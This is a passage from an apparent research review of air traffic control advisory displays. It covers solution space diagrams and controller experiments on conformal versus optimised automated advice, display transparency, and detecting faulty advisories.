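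If such a delay made the software place B 5 miles too far south in the example, B's zone at 260 knots would cover headings from 229 to 277. A right turn of 8 degrees, to heading 278, would then look sufficient but would take A within 1.4 miles of B. An advisory computed from the same data could fall in this false gap and would look safe on the diagram. The only clue would be that the zone no longer lines up with B's position on the radar screen, and this mismatch gets harder to see with distance. Beyond about 50 miles, according to Borst and colleagues, even an error of 7.5 miles is too small to notice by eye.

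Clutter makes such clues harder to use. Westin's main scenario kept between 19 and 22 aircraft in the sector at any time, so about twenty others could contribute zones to a selected aircraft's diagram. The clear area is still correct when zones overlap, and a controller who only wants a safe heading can ignore which aircraft each zone belongs to. But anyone trying to understand or check an advisory needs to know which aircraft produced which zone.

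Finally, the diagram does not rank the clear points. Borst and colleagues distinguish a productive instruction, which takes the aircraft close to its planned destination, from an efficient one, which changes its present course and speed as little as possible and adds few miles. They leave the controller to balance the two. An algorithm has to choose one of the clear points, and its choice depends on its criterion. A program that minimized the change to A's velocity line would speed A up to 317 knots and turn it 14.5 degrees to the right. One that avoided changes of speed would rate turns of 29 degrees left and 29 degrees right equally. One designed to spare the controller's attention might choose the left turn, since A then passes behind B.

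### Planned routes in space and time

The basic diagram suits a controller who gives one heading or speed at a time. Planners in Europe and the United States want aircraft to follow agreed routes with a set time for reaching each point. An aircraft that turns to avoid a conflict must then return to its route and still arrive on time. The basic diagram maps only velocities, so it does not show the return to the route or the arrival time.

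Researchers tried to draw the constraints on the route itself well before the Delft group did. In the 1990s a European consortium called PHARE set out to give controllers automatic solutions to conflicts but dropped the idea early because controllers opposed it. It instead built the Highly Interactive Problem Solver (HIPS), which marked the stretches of a selected aircraft's route where conflicts could occur and updated them whenever the controller altered the route. HIPS had acceptance problems too. *Solution Space Concept* (Klomp, Riegman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the marked areas did not always match the controllers' own sense of how serious a problem was, and that the conflict detector and the problem solver sometimes gave inconsistent results, which made controllers distrust both.

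The choice of visualization also affects behaviour. Lyu, Borst and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?*, found that in light traffic people responded faster with HIPS but left smaller safety margins, while the solution space diagram received better ratings and led to more varied actions.

Klomp and colleagues start from the fixed arrival time. Suppose A must reach a point 80 miles ahead at the time it would have got there at 260 knots. If the controller inserts a waypoint to one side, A has farther to fly and must speed up. Waypoints that require the same extra speed lie on an ellipse with A at one focus and the destination at the other, because the distances from any point on an ellipse to its two foci add up to the same total.

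If one ignores wind and the time taken to turn, the greatest possible detour is at the halfway point:

sideways distance = (D / 2) × √((V / V₀)² − 1)

Here D is the distance to the destination, V₀ the original speed and V the new one. If A flies ten knots faster, it can deviate about 11 miles to either side. At its maximum of 320 knots, it could deviate almost 29 miles. The ellipse for the maximum speed therefore encloses nearly every place where the controller could put a waypoint, apart from a few that would require too sharp a turn.

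The software then tests the points inside the ellipse one at a time. It calculates the new route through each point, with its two straight legs and higher speed, and compares it with the predicted routes of all the other aircraft. Points that would cause a loss of separation become red. A surrounding amber band marks points that meet the separation minimum, but only narrowly. The controller can place the waypoint anywhere else inside the ellipse, and the aircraft should pass all the others safely and still be on time.

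A second display, for speed, plots distance left to fly on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis. An aircraft appears as a sloping line, which is shallower the faster it flies. Other traffic appears as blocked areas. Traffic whose area lies below the line will pass in front of the aircraft, and traffic whose area lies above it will pass behind. A symmetrical area means the paths cross at a right angle, while an area that slants one way or the other means the traffic is coming from behind or from ahead. The two displays are linked, so a later arrival time for A leaves more room for detours on the map, and an earlier one leaves less.

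Klomp and colleagues also sketched a third display for altitude, which would fill the largest gap in the original diagram. The prototypes tested with controllers in *Solution Space Concept for Trajectory-Based Air Traffic Control* (Klomp, 2023) did not include it. They also treated every prediction as certain, which Klomp thinks needs fixing before the displays can gain acceptance in operational centres. The amber band allows for some error, but the designer sets its width, and it does not widen when the forecast becomes less accurate.

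A single waypoint is easy to understand but may not be enough in a busy sector. Zou and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm that searches for routes with up to five waypoints, using the same safe and unsafe areas that a controller would see. The fastest of their three methods found a conflict-free route in 98.5% of cases, and its quicker variant needed less than 4 milliseconds on average with a grid of 5-mile squares. When only one waypoint was allowed, the success rate dropped sharply as traffic increased. The algorithm's speed would also let a controller try out a change on the display and see the consequences immediately. The algorithm assumes constant speed and level flight, and the study did not test whether controllers understand or accept the routes.

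Zou and colleagues' algorithm can, however, make the trade-off between extra separation and delay explicit, because a single weight controls it. At zero, the algorithm searches only for the quickest safe route, and at one, only for the largest separation. They suggest letting controllers set the weight. A controller who had set it would know part of the reason for the advice.

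## Laboratory experiments that varied the diagram

Several small experiments, most of them at Delft University of Technology, have compared simpler and richer displays for controllers who receive automated advice. The researchers looked at whether people accept an advisory, understand it, and notice when it is wrong. Richer displays generally improved understanding, and in some conditions they helped people deal with faulty advice. Nobody has shown that richer displays increase acceptance overall, but the experiments were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

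### Nine trainees and two displays

Westin's experiment is the most directly relevant to whether transparency can replace conformance. Nine trainee controllers received conformal and non-conformal advice on both the heading band, which covers only the aircraft's current speed, and the fuller triangle display.

The trainees were six men and three women from the same Swedish class, with an average age of 26. They had finished basic training and had a year of on-the-job training ahead of them. Westin chose trainees partly because an earlier study had found that the diagram helped novices more than experienced controllers. But trainees may not have a settled way of solving conflicts yet, which makes it hard to design advice to match. Westin and colleagues also note that the trainees had trained to handle traffic around airports, whereas the simulator showed an en-route sector.

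The experiment took three weeks. In the first week the trainees solved conflicts by hand in ten two-minute scenarios, using only the heading band. Four scenarios contained the same right-angle conflict, disguised. In the second week the researchers looked for the most persistent pattern in each trainee's four solutions and turned it into that trainee's conformal advisory. They used a contrasting solution from another trainee as the non-conformal advisory.

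In the third week each trainee did one session per display. Each session began with 20 minutes of training, followed by five short scenarios. Two of the scenarios contained the test conflict, one with the conformal advisory and the other with the non-conformal one. The trainee had 30 seconds to rate their agreement on a scale of 1 to 100 and then accept or reject the advice. Westin told the trainees beforehand that every advisory would be safe, though not necessarily efficient.

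Nine trainees each responded to four advisories, for a total of 36 decisions. They accepted 26 (72.2%), and the display made no difference to that number.

| Measure | Heading band | Triangle display |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 13 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Median response time to non-conformal advice | 10.2 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Median number of times trainees inspected the diagram | 37 | 33 |

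Trainees accepted 14 of 18 conformal advisories (77.8%) and 12 of 18 non-conformal ones (66.7%), a difference of only two decisions. A statistical test across the four combinations of display and advice gave a p-value of 0.896, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about nine times in ten.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of conformance or transparency. Treating the 36 decisions as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval for the conformance gap, from 18 percentage points in favour of non-conformal advice to 40 points in favour of conformal advice. That range includes both zero and the 18-point gap in the MUFASA experiment. The interval for the difference between the displays is about 29 points either way, so the triangle display could have affected acceptance as much as conformance did in MUFASA, and this experiment would probably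 have missed it.

The researchers have described the result in different ways. Westin and colleagues first presented it as a replication of the MUFASA finding, although with a much smaller difference. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, wrote that the trainees favoured conformal solutions about as much as in previous studies, but that the effect was not significant. In the thesis, Westin rejects the hypothesis that conformance matters less when transparency is high. This conclusion goes too far, because it requires evidence that the gap stayed about the same with the triangle display, and there were only nine decisions for each combination.

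Trainees gave non-conformal advice lower agreement ratings than conformal advice with the heading band, but higher ratings with the more transparent triangle display, where non-conformal advice got the highest ratings of all. Westin suggests that the triangle display helped trainees understand these advisories and drew their attention to solutions they had not thought of. But the p-value for the agreement ratings was 0.954, so there is no statistical reason to think the pattern is more than noise, and acceptance did not follow it.

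### Whose solution was it?

The trainees had worked out the "conformal" solutions on the heading band, so these may not have matched their style on the triangle display. This is a serious flaw in the design because such a mismatch would shrink the gap between conformal and non-conformal advice, which is the same effect that the transparency hypothesis predicts and that Westin was looking for. Even if the gap had clearly disappeared, nobody could have told whether the triangle display had made unfamiliar advice easier to understand or had made the trainee's own earlier solution look clumsy.

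However, the flaw probably had little effect on the numbers. Trainees tended to give more speed commands with the triangle display, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.072), and three of the nine trainees accounted for most of it. The median was half a speed command with either display, and the number of heading commands hardly changed. For most trainees, a turn recorded on the heading band was probably still a reasonable guide to what they would do on the triangle display.

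How the researchers defined a trainee's style may have mattered more. Westin and colleagues found four reasonable ways to classify the solutions, and the same person could be consistent under one and inconsistent under another. They concede that basing the advisories on a different classification might have changed which ones some participants accepted or rejected.

A better experiment would record each person's solutions on both displays and prepare a separate conformal advisory for each display. This would take more simulator time, but any remaining difference would be easier to interpret.

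### Other evidence on acceptance

Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues (2014) also found no main effect of transparency on acceptance in an earlier Delft experiment with twelve aerospace students, *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories*. Transparency did interact significantly with conflict geometry, meaning that its effect depended on how the two aircraft's paths met.

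Such an interaction is plausible. When two aircraft fly nearly parallel courses, their relative velocity is small, so a small change of speed can turn it far enough to resolve the conflict. A controller can see this option on a display that shows the full range of speeds, but not on one that shows only headings. The same change of speed turns the relative velocity much less when the courses cross at a right angle. It is uncertain whether this explains the students' behaviour, but it is a reason to be careful with Westin's result, since all 36 advisories concerned one right-angle conflict. Goritzlehner and colleagues regarded their experiment as exploratory and proposed a larger one with professional controllers.

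Acceptance is also a poor measure when people accept almost everything. In Westin's separate experiment on whether controllers prefer human to automated advice, five experienced controllers used the heading band and accepted 19 of 20 advisories. One said there had been no reason to distrust them. No display could have raised acceptance much in that group, and we can learn little about what controllers understood from the fact that they accepted nearly every advisory.

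### Understanding what the software is doing

The nine trainees' opinions differed more clearly between the two displays than their decisions did. They found the triangle display significantly easier to use for combined changes of heading and speed, but also significantly more cluttered. Westin also asked them to mark their preference on a line between the two displays. They strongly favoured the triangle display for giving an overview of the options and for helping them understand why the system suggested a solution, and they marked it almost as strongly as the more cluttered of the two.

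Trainees who said they understood why the system had suggested a solution probably meant that they could see why it would work. Neither display gave a reason for the advice, and no software had chosen it, since it came from the trainees' own recordings. Westin did not test what the trainees had understood.

*Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* (Berning, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft, used questions with right and wrong answers. The software was a real route-finding algorithm. It divides the sector into square cells and works out which ones the aircraft could reach at set times without turning too sharply. It then discards routes that pass too close to an obstacle or take too long, and picks either the shortest remaining route or the one with the largest separation from obstacles.

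Berning drew these steps on a version of the elliptical display that shows where a controller can place a new waypoint. At the lowest of four levels, participants saw only the proposed route and the safe and unsafe areas. Each higher level added part of the algorithm's reasoning, in one of two orders. The "top-down" order started with the result, showing the acceptable cells in shades of green by rank. It then added the cells the algorithm had rejected, in red for conflicts and blue for delays, and finally the grid and the limits on turning. The "bottom-up" order started with the grid and ended with the ranking.

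Ten students and staff members worked through five static traffic scenes in each order. At every level they answered the same four-part set of questions:

- Where was the software trying to send the aircraft, or by what route?
- Was it looking for a short path or a wide margin?
- Why had it not considered a certain point on the map?
- Which of its settings would have to change to make another point acceptable?

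Everyone answered the question about the destination or route correctly from the start. On the other three questions, accuracy and confidence rose significantly as Berning added information. The top-down order helped people identify the software's strategy sooner, while the bottom-up order helped them predict the effect of changing a setting. Participants split evenly on which order they preferred for the experiment, although Berning had expected the top-down order to be better overall. Most thought the top-down order would suit controllers at work, because the information most relevant to a decision appears earlier.

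Part of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because colouring the cells by rank shows whether an algorithm gives priority to short routes or wide margins, which a map of safe areas cannot show. Participants also saw each scene four times in succession, each time with more information, so some of the gain may have come from having longer to think. Still, the experiment shows that people can read an algorithm's criteria from a drawing, including why it ranks one safe route above another, information that Westin's triangle display did not contain.

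It is less clear whether a working controller could use such a drawing. Berning's participants had up to seven and a half minutes for a static scene, while Westin's trainees had 30 seconds in moving traffic. Some of Berning's participants found the fullest version overwhelming. Berning also noticed that participants concentrated on the algorithm instead of the overall traffic situation, which would be a problem for someone who may have to take over when the software fails. One remedy Berning discusses is to show more detail only when the user asks for it.

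Berning's thesis suggests that transparency could partly replace conformance and let designers offer better solutions that look less familiar. The experiment did not test this, and Berning did not ask participants whether they would have accepted the proposed routes. Knowing that an algorithm always looks for the shortest path might reassure some controllers and give others a good reason to overrule it.

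### Noticing that the advice is wrong

In the experiments described so far, rejecting an advisory was a matter of preference, but Borst and colleagues (2017) made some of the advice dangerous. Their sixteen participants were Delft students and staff who already knew the solution space diagram but had never worked as controllers. All used the triangle display, and eight could also highlight which no-go zone belonged to which aircraft. The other eight had to match zones to aircraft by eye.

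The researchers scripted four advisories for each scenario. In half of the scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. The diagram showed that aircraft's no-go zone in the wrong place, and three of the four advisories were wrong as a result. The participants knew that such errors could occur and had seen two during training. If they did not respond to an advisory within 30 seconds, the simulator carried it out automatically.

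The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and counted a diagnosis as correct only if the person identified the faulty aircraft and described the error. In complex traffic, the group with highlighting made significantly more correct diagnoses (p = 0.046). In simpler traffic, the groups did not differ significantly, perhaps because a misplaced zone is easier to spot when aircraft fly in orderly streams. With eight people per group and many measures, a p-value just under 0.05 is modest evidence, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

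When using the accept and reject buttons, however, both groups accepted most of the sound advice and often accepted the faulty advice too. The group with highlighting rejected more of the faulty advice, but the difference was not significant. Three of the sixteen participants rejected nearly all the faulty advisories, and two rejected none.

The simulator's design largely explains this. Participants could steer an aircraft only after it had received an advisory, but they could do so whether they accepted or rejected the advisory. Ten of the sixteen, including most of those with highlighting, treated advisories mainly as a way to gain control. They clicked a button, often "accept", which was placed above "reject", and then steered the aircraft as they wished. Others noticed a problem with the advice but wrongly thought it was inefficient rather than unsafe, so they accepted it and adjusted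 the course afterwards.

The recorded comments showed that highlighting helped people find the fault, though clicks alone would have shown very little effect. People who found a fault did not always reject the advice. In an operational system, controllers would need to both find the fault and reject the advice, because a controller who accepts a bad instruction and plans to correct it has already sent an aircraft the wrong way.

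Highlighting also had drawbacks. When there was a fault in simple traffic, participants with highlighting took longer to respond and opened more diagrams, although the researchers had expected it to save time. It seems to have encouraged them to explore. Some found a better solution that involved moving another aircraft and were frustrated that they could not carry it out in the simulator.

Borst and colleagues concluded that showing people every workable solution also makes them more likely to disagree with the one the automation recommends. This supports the prediction that a clearer display can make people less likely to accept sound but unfamiliar advice. The evidence is indirect because the experiment did not vary conformance, and some participants without highlighting also tried to take over from the automation.

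### Advice that fails for the first time

Fitri Trapsilawati, Christopher Wickens and their colleagues studied wrong advice with participants who had experience of air traffic control. They used a side view of the traffic, which plotted altitude against distance along the track, instead of the solution space diagram. An ordinary radar display shows traffic from above, so the controller can't see from it whether a climbing aircraft will meet another one on the way up.

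In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) explains the idea behind the work by comparing automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. While it works correctly, software that recommends decisions helps people more than software that only presents information, but it does more harm when it fails because people have stopped following the situation closely themselves. The first failure does the most harm because nobody expects it. The usual remedy is to automate less, but this also gives up some of the benefit. Wickens wanted to know whether a display that keeps people aware of the traffic could reduce the harm without that loss.

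The talk combines two experiments with 48 participants, half of whom had the side view. All participants first worked with an aid that always gave good advice. Then the aid recommended a manoeuvre, such as a climb, that solved the original conflict but sent the aircraft into another one. The researchers recorded how often participants kept the aircraft properly separated and asked them questions about the traffic, such as an aircraft's relative altitude.

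While the aid was working properly, the side view improved performance only a little. When the aid first failed, participants without the side view did much worse than usual, while the performance of those with it fell far less. Participants with the side view also answered the questions about the traffic more accurately. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) report in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* that both the aid and the side view helped novices as well as professionals, in light and heavy traffic, even when the aid was imperfect.

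In an experiment with 24 participants, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, 2017) found that advice from an imperfect aid helped at every traffic density they tested, provided its reliability stayed above a certain threshold. The imperfect aid in Wickens's talk failed in one trial out of six. A controller who accepted everything from such an aid would regularly create new conflicts, so a display that raised acceptance of good and bad advice alike would make matters worse.

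These experiments offer the best evidence here that a display can make bad advice less dangerous, because they measured whether the aircraft stayed apart. But a person can experience a first failure only once, so the comparison rests on only roughly 24 people in each group. The side view also gave controllers a picture of height that the radar display lacked. The solution space diagram mostly redraws horizontal information that is already on the screen, so it may help less.

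Wickens uses the term "transparency" for both an explanation of the automation and a clear picture of the data it uses. The side view provides only the picture of the data.

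## The MAHALO experiment on conformance and transparency

Westin tested nine trainees, too few to show whether a clearer display can make up for unfamiliar advice. The MAHALO project, which ended in November 2022, studied the same question with more than thirty working controllers in Italy and Sweden, varying the kind of advice and the display together.

The kind of advice mattered, but controllers' preferences differed between the two countries and from one conflict to the next. The display made no overall difference. The project team concluded that advisory software should adapt to the individual controller. The data better support the narrower conclusion that controllers differ in how far apart they want two aircraft to pass and tend to like advice less when it aims for a different distance.

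### Three kinds of advice on three displays

A personal advisory followed the individual controller's habits, and a group advisory followed the pooled habits of the controllers in the sample. An optimised advisory was not based on controllers' habits.

The simplest display showed only a line for the advised heading. The second added the solution space diagram, with green rings for speed and red no-go zones. The third added a short text to the line and diagram, explaining the chosen solution and giving its target CPA. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display, so the researchers could compare each person's responses across them.

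The team had originally planned a more ambitious text, which Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) described in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*. It would have explained why the software chose one solution over another, for example because it took the aircraft less far off its route. As Westin and colleagues describe the trials, the three displays differed mainly in how much they revealed about the target CPA. A controller who reads that A will pass 10.5 miles from B knows the software's target but has no reason to think 10.5 miles is better than 7. The experiment can therefore show whether disclosing the target helps, but it provides much less evidence on whether justifying it would help.

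### The controllers and their tasks

Bonelli, Borst and colleagues report in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* that twenty controllers took part in Italy in December 2021 and January 2022, and sixteen in Sweden the following spring. The Swedish trials took place at the Malmö centre, according to MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022). But Westin and colleagues count 34 participants in all. They found errors in the data of two and analysed the other 32, eighteen Italians and fourteen Swedes. The Italians averaged 21.3 years of experience and the Swedes 16.5, compared with an average of 2.5 years in the MUFASA experiment, so most of them had had plenty of time to develop a settled style.

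The controllers first took a pre-test in which they solved conflicts without advice. It consisted of six traffic scenarios, each run six times, so each controller faced 36 conflicts. The simulated sector was about 100 miles across and held up to 22 aircraft. Each scenario lasted two and a half minutes at twice normal speed and contained one conflict, between two aircraft at the same level. The designers put these aircraft on an exact collision course, with a CPA of zero, so that the geometry would not favour one solution over another. They also rotated the traffic to make the repetitions hard to recognise.

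The main trials followed six weeks later in Italy and four weeks later in Sweden, and used two of the six scenarios. The aircraft converged at 68 degrees in one scenario and at 134 degrees, closer to head-on, in the other. An automated agent did the routine work of taking over flights, handing them on and clearing them to climb or descend. When it detected the conflict, it proposed a new heading for one of the two aircraft, and the controller had to respond.

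| Response | What the controller keeps | What the controller changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The whole advisory | Nothing |
| Nudge | The aircraft and the direction of the turn | The size of the turn, for instance by 5 degrees |
| Adjust | The aircraft | The direction of the turn |
| Change | The aircraft | A new level replaces the turn |
| Reject (Sweden only) | Nothing | The controller may steer the other aircraft instead |

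The simulator then paused while the controller rated their agreement with the advisory on a scale of 0 to 100. The controller also used six-point scales to rate their understanding of why the system had given that advisory and whether the system had solved the conflict as they would have. The researchers also recorded response time, workload and how far the controller's final solution departed from the target CPA.

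The missing "reject" button makes the Italian responses harder to interpret. Bonelli and colleagues, writing before the Swedish trials had finished, reported that outright rejection had been rare in Italy. But according to the final account, Italian participants could not choose to move the other aircraft, because even their least willing response still moved the advised one. Westin and colleagues therefore analysed the two countries separately. They also treated the responses as ranks, from accepting to rejecting, so the results cannot be compared with MUFASA's acceptance rates.

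### Where the advice came from

The group advice came from a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognise patterns in images. Its input was the solution space diagram. Nunes and colleagues rotated each diagram so that the aircraft's current heading pointed up, cut away the lower half and reduced the rest to 128 by 64 pixels. Including the lower half did not improve the network's performance. The final version sorted each diagram into one of sixteen classes of turn, most of them 5 degrees wide, covering turns of up to 45 degrees to either side. A controller who had turned aircraft A 15 degrees to the right supplied an example for the class "11 to 15 degrees right".

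This method lets the program and the controller work from the same diagram, but the network cannot learn what the diagram leaves out. That includes level changes, which Nunes and colleagues call the most common way of solving en-route conflicts.

The Italian group model was trained on 720 solutions. The Swedish group model was trained on 1,296, including all 720 Italian ones, so more than half of the solutions behind the Swedish controllers' "group" advice came from Italians. This matters if controllers in different countries have different habits, as the earlier comparison of Lisbon and Malmö suggests they may.

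The team had also hoped to train a separate network for each controller. In *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues had trained personal models for twelve novices, which predicted each person's solutions better than a model trained on everyone. The predictions were best for people who solved conflicts consistently. In MAHALO, however, each controller had supplied only six solutions to each scenario, and the personal networks were too unstable to use. The researchers instead looked for recurring patterns in each controller's solutions and built the personal advisories from those. Linköping University's *MAHALO* calls this conventional data analysis, as opposed to machine learning.

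Hand-built advice is adequate for an experiment about conformance if it matches how each controller resolves conflicts, but in many cases the match was probably poor. A few controllers were consistent, turning the same aircraft behind the other every time with a similar margin. Most varied the aircraft, the direction and the separation, so there was often no single pattern to copy. The advisories also could not match some habits, because each one turned only one aircraft. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's report to the European Union, acknowledges that this did not suit controllers who turn both aircraft slightly. It also could not suit controllers who would rather have changed an aircraft's level.

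For the optimised advice, the team combined a fixed algorithm with a learning program. The algorithm calculates a heading for the selected aircraft as if other aircraft repelled it and its destination attracted it. The learning program used Q-learning, which tries options, scores the results and gradually settles on those that score best. It chose two of the algorithm's settings, the target separation and how far ahead to look. Its score depended on avoiding losses of separation and keeping aircraft close to their routes.

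The program ended up with very different settings in the two countries.

| Optimised advice | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Target CPA, 68-degree conflict | 6.6 miles | 10.7 miles |
| Target CPA, 134-degree conflict | 7.7 miles | 10.5 miles |
| Time of the advisory | 20 seconds into the scenario | 96 to 114 seconds into the scenario |
| Compared with most personal advisories | Earlier, with a smaller turn and a tighter margin | Later, with a wider margin |

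Westin and colleagues trace this to the options the program could choose from, which differed between the two simulations. The practical consequence is large. For two aircraft at the same speed and the same distance d from their crossing point, the earlier formula for a right-angle conflict extends to any angle α between their tracks:

CPA distance = 2 × d × sin(α/2) × sin(θ/2)

In the 68-degree conflict, if both aircraft are 40 miles from the crossing point, a target separation of 6.6 miles requires a 17-degree turn and a target of 10.7 miles requires a 28-degree turn. If the turn starts at 25 miles instead, the wider target requires 45 degrees. Both countries' advice was labelled "optimised", but the Italians saw an early, gentle turn, while the Swedes saw a late manoeuvre that aimed for twice the legal minimum. The Swedish version seems unlikely to be the best way of keeping aircraft close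 to their routes.

### What controllers preferred in each conflict

The pattern of preferences changed from conflict to conflict.

| Conflict | Highest agreement | What controllers generally did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised | Accepted optimised advice as given and nudged the other two kinds |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised, both ahead of group | Accepted personal advice as given, often nudged optimised advice, and nudged or adjusted group advice |
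| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group, both ahead of optimised | Accepted personal and group advice as given, and often nudged or adjusted optimised advice |

The controllers' corrections mostly agree with their ratings. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they changed the separation by an average of 0.54 miles for optimised advice, 1.62 for personal advice and 1.52 for advice from the group model. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, the averages were 0.70 miles for personal advice, 1.45 for group advice and 2.02 for optimised advice, although no two of these differed significantly. Swedish controllers also responded faster to personal than to group advice in that conflict.

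The Swedish 68-degree conflict also shows that agreement and acceptance can differ. Controllers there rated optimised advice well above group advice and about as high as personal advice, yet they moved it two miles from its target. They apparently approved of the plan but reduced the margin. This fits Westin's earlier suggestion that controllers keep to a broad plan but are flexible about the exact turn, although here they insisted on changing the margin.

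Transparency had no significant main effect, meaning that responses did not differ significantly between displays when averaged over the three kinds of advice. Responses were slightly, but not significantly, worse when the advice was more transparent.

This null result is limited because the researchers could separate the effect of the display from that of the advice only for agreement, workload, response time and the change in separation. For acceptance, understanding and similarity to the controller's own solution, they used Friedman's test, which compares all nine combinations at once and can show only that some differ. Also, with 14 or 18 people, a paired comparison is likely to detect only a fairly large effect of around 0.7 or 0.8 standard deviations.

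The display also had little room to help. The Swedish controllers already understood most of the advice with the plain line. For personal advice on that display, the middle half of their ratings lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale. One turn to separate two aircraft is easy for someone with sixteen years in the job. The simulator could also display VERA, which MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* lists among the Maastricht centre's established tools for detecting and resolving conflicts. Some controllers may therefore have been able to check the separation without the advisory. Each controller also saw every kind of advice on all three displays, so someone who had read the target in the text could remember it when a similar advisory appeared as a bare line. Varying the order spreads this effect across the displays but does not remove it.

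The team recorded the Swedish controllers' eye movements, which could have shown whether they read the text at all, but eye movements are not among the seven measures that Westin and colleagues report.

Display and advice interacted once, in the Italian 134-degree conflict (F(4,68) = 3.57, p = .011). As the display became more transparent, agreement with group advice rose, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. Follow-up tests gave p-values of .021 for personal advice and .004 for optimised advice. These tests appear to compare each trend with the trend for group advice, which would leave it uncertain whether agreement with personal advice fell by more than chance. This was also the only interaction found out of a possible sixteen, one for each of four measures in four conflicts. If the display never changed the effect of the advice, and the tests were independent, there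 would still be about a one in six chance of getting at least one p-value this small.

### Advice that did not match its label

The Italian controllers rated optimised advice as closer than personal advice to their own solution. The difference was significant with the plain line in the 68-degree conflict (p = .005). An experiment on conformance depends on controllers finding the personal advice more familiar, which they did not do here.

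The results form a much clearer pattern when advice is grouped by how familiar it seemed to the controllers instead of by the researchers' labels. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, optimised advice seemed most familiar and received the highest agreement. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, personal and optimised advice both seemed more familiar than group advice and received higher agreement. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, the same was true of personal and group advice compared with optimised advice. On this reading, controllers like advice that resembles what they would do, as MUFASA found, and MAHALO's models were often poor at producing it.

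The weakness of this reading is that controllers gave both ratings within moments of each other, after deciding what to do. Someone who had just accepted an advisory might easily say both that it was right and that it was what they would have done, so we cannot tell from the ratings which judgement came first. The corrections to the separation are somewhat better evidence because they record what controllers did.

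Timing, rather than style, could explain much of the reversal between the countries. The Italian optimised advice arrived after 20 seconds, probably before many controllers had made a plan, and involved a small turn that left time for correction. The Swedish optimised advice arrived more than a minute later, when controllers would have been watching the two aircraft converge and would probably have had a solution in mind. Controllers might prefer the Italian advice whatever their own style. The trials cannot separate the effect of timing from that of conformance, because timing, size of turn and target CPA all changed together.

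Westin and colleagues suggest that the results were inconsistent because six solutions per scenario were too few to define a personal model, and because the optimised models differed so much between the simulations. Both explanations are convincing, and both mean that "personal" and "optimised" advice were not the same in Italy as in Sweden.

### Controllers who wanted a different separation

During the pre-test, the researchers noticed that controllers seemed to form two groups according to the separation they usually left. They then compared each controller's average with the target CPA of the optimised advice. In each scenario, they split the controllers into a half closer to the target and a half farther from it, with nine controllers in each half in Italy and seven in Sweden.

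The closer half generally responded better to optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, with the text on the screen, the closer half were significantly more willing to accept the advice. Their median change to the target separation was zero, while the farther half changed it by 2.57 miles. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, again with the text, the closer half reduced the 10.5-mile separation by about one mile and the farther half by more than three.

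The researchers' explanation is that a more transparent display makes the target CPA easier to see, so controllers can compare it with the separation they prefer. They are content if the two match and more likely to interfere if they don't. Transparency would then raise agreement for some controllers and lower it for others, leaving the average almost unchanged. This is one way the two predictions from ecological interface design could both come true and cancel each other out.

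Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, the farther half agreed more with the optimised advice when the screen showed only a line (p = .031). With the text shown, the closer half agreed more, although this difference was not significant (p = .094). Controllers who could not see the target may have liked the look of the turn, then thought less of it after reading the number. The general pattern also appeared in both countries, despite very different targets of 10.5 miles in Sweden and about 7 miles in Italy. The closer half were the people whose habits came nearest to their country's target, so they are unlikely to have been simply cautious people or people who agree with everything.

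But the researchers had many chances to find a difference. Seven measures, four conflicts and three displays make 84 possible comparisons, of which about four would reach the usual 5% threshold by luck. Westin and colleagues list eleven differences as significant, one of them with a p-value of exactly .050. Ten of the eleven favour the closer half, which is more than luck would normally produce. However, the measures overlap, because a controller who dislikes an advisory will mark it down on several scales. Only the Italian difference between zero and 2.57 miles would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

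The division into halves was also rather arbitrary. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, the dividing line was about 2.5 miles from the target, so two controllers with nearly the same habits could be put in different halves. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, the closer half extended to 1.0 mile from the target and the farther half began at 1.1 miles. A controller 1.5 miles from the target was therefore in the farther half, but would have been in the closer half in any of the other three conflicts.

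The explanation holds only if the gap between the halves grows as the display reveals more. Six of the eleven significant differences occurred with the text, four with the plain line and one with the diagram alone. However, a difference that is significant on one display and not on another may be nearly the same size on both, especially with seven people in a group. In several cases the gap ran in the same direction on all three displays. Westin and colleagues don't report a test of whether the gap itself changes with the display, which would be the proper check. They also name the Swedish 134-degree conflict as an exception to the pattern.

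The results for personal advice fit this explanation less well. A display that exposes mismatches should not harm advice that matches, so agreement with personal advice should hold steady or rise. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement fell for both personal and optimised advice but rose for group advice. The explanation could still hold if the personal advice was also a poor match, which is quite possible given how the team had to build it. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), by researchers in Germany and Singapore, raises another possibility, that a clear display can show controllers that a familiar solution is inefficient. Neither idea explains why agreement with group advice rose.

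The explanation is plausible and the Italian corrections support it, but the experiment was not designed to test it. A better trial would measure each controller's preferred separation beforehand, offer advice that differed only in its target CPA, and show or hide the target.

### How far the results favour personalisation

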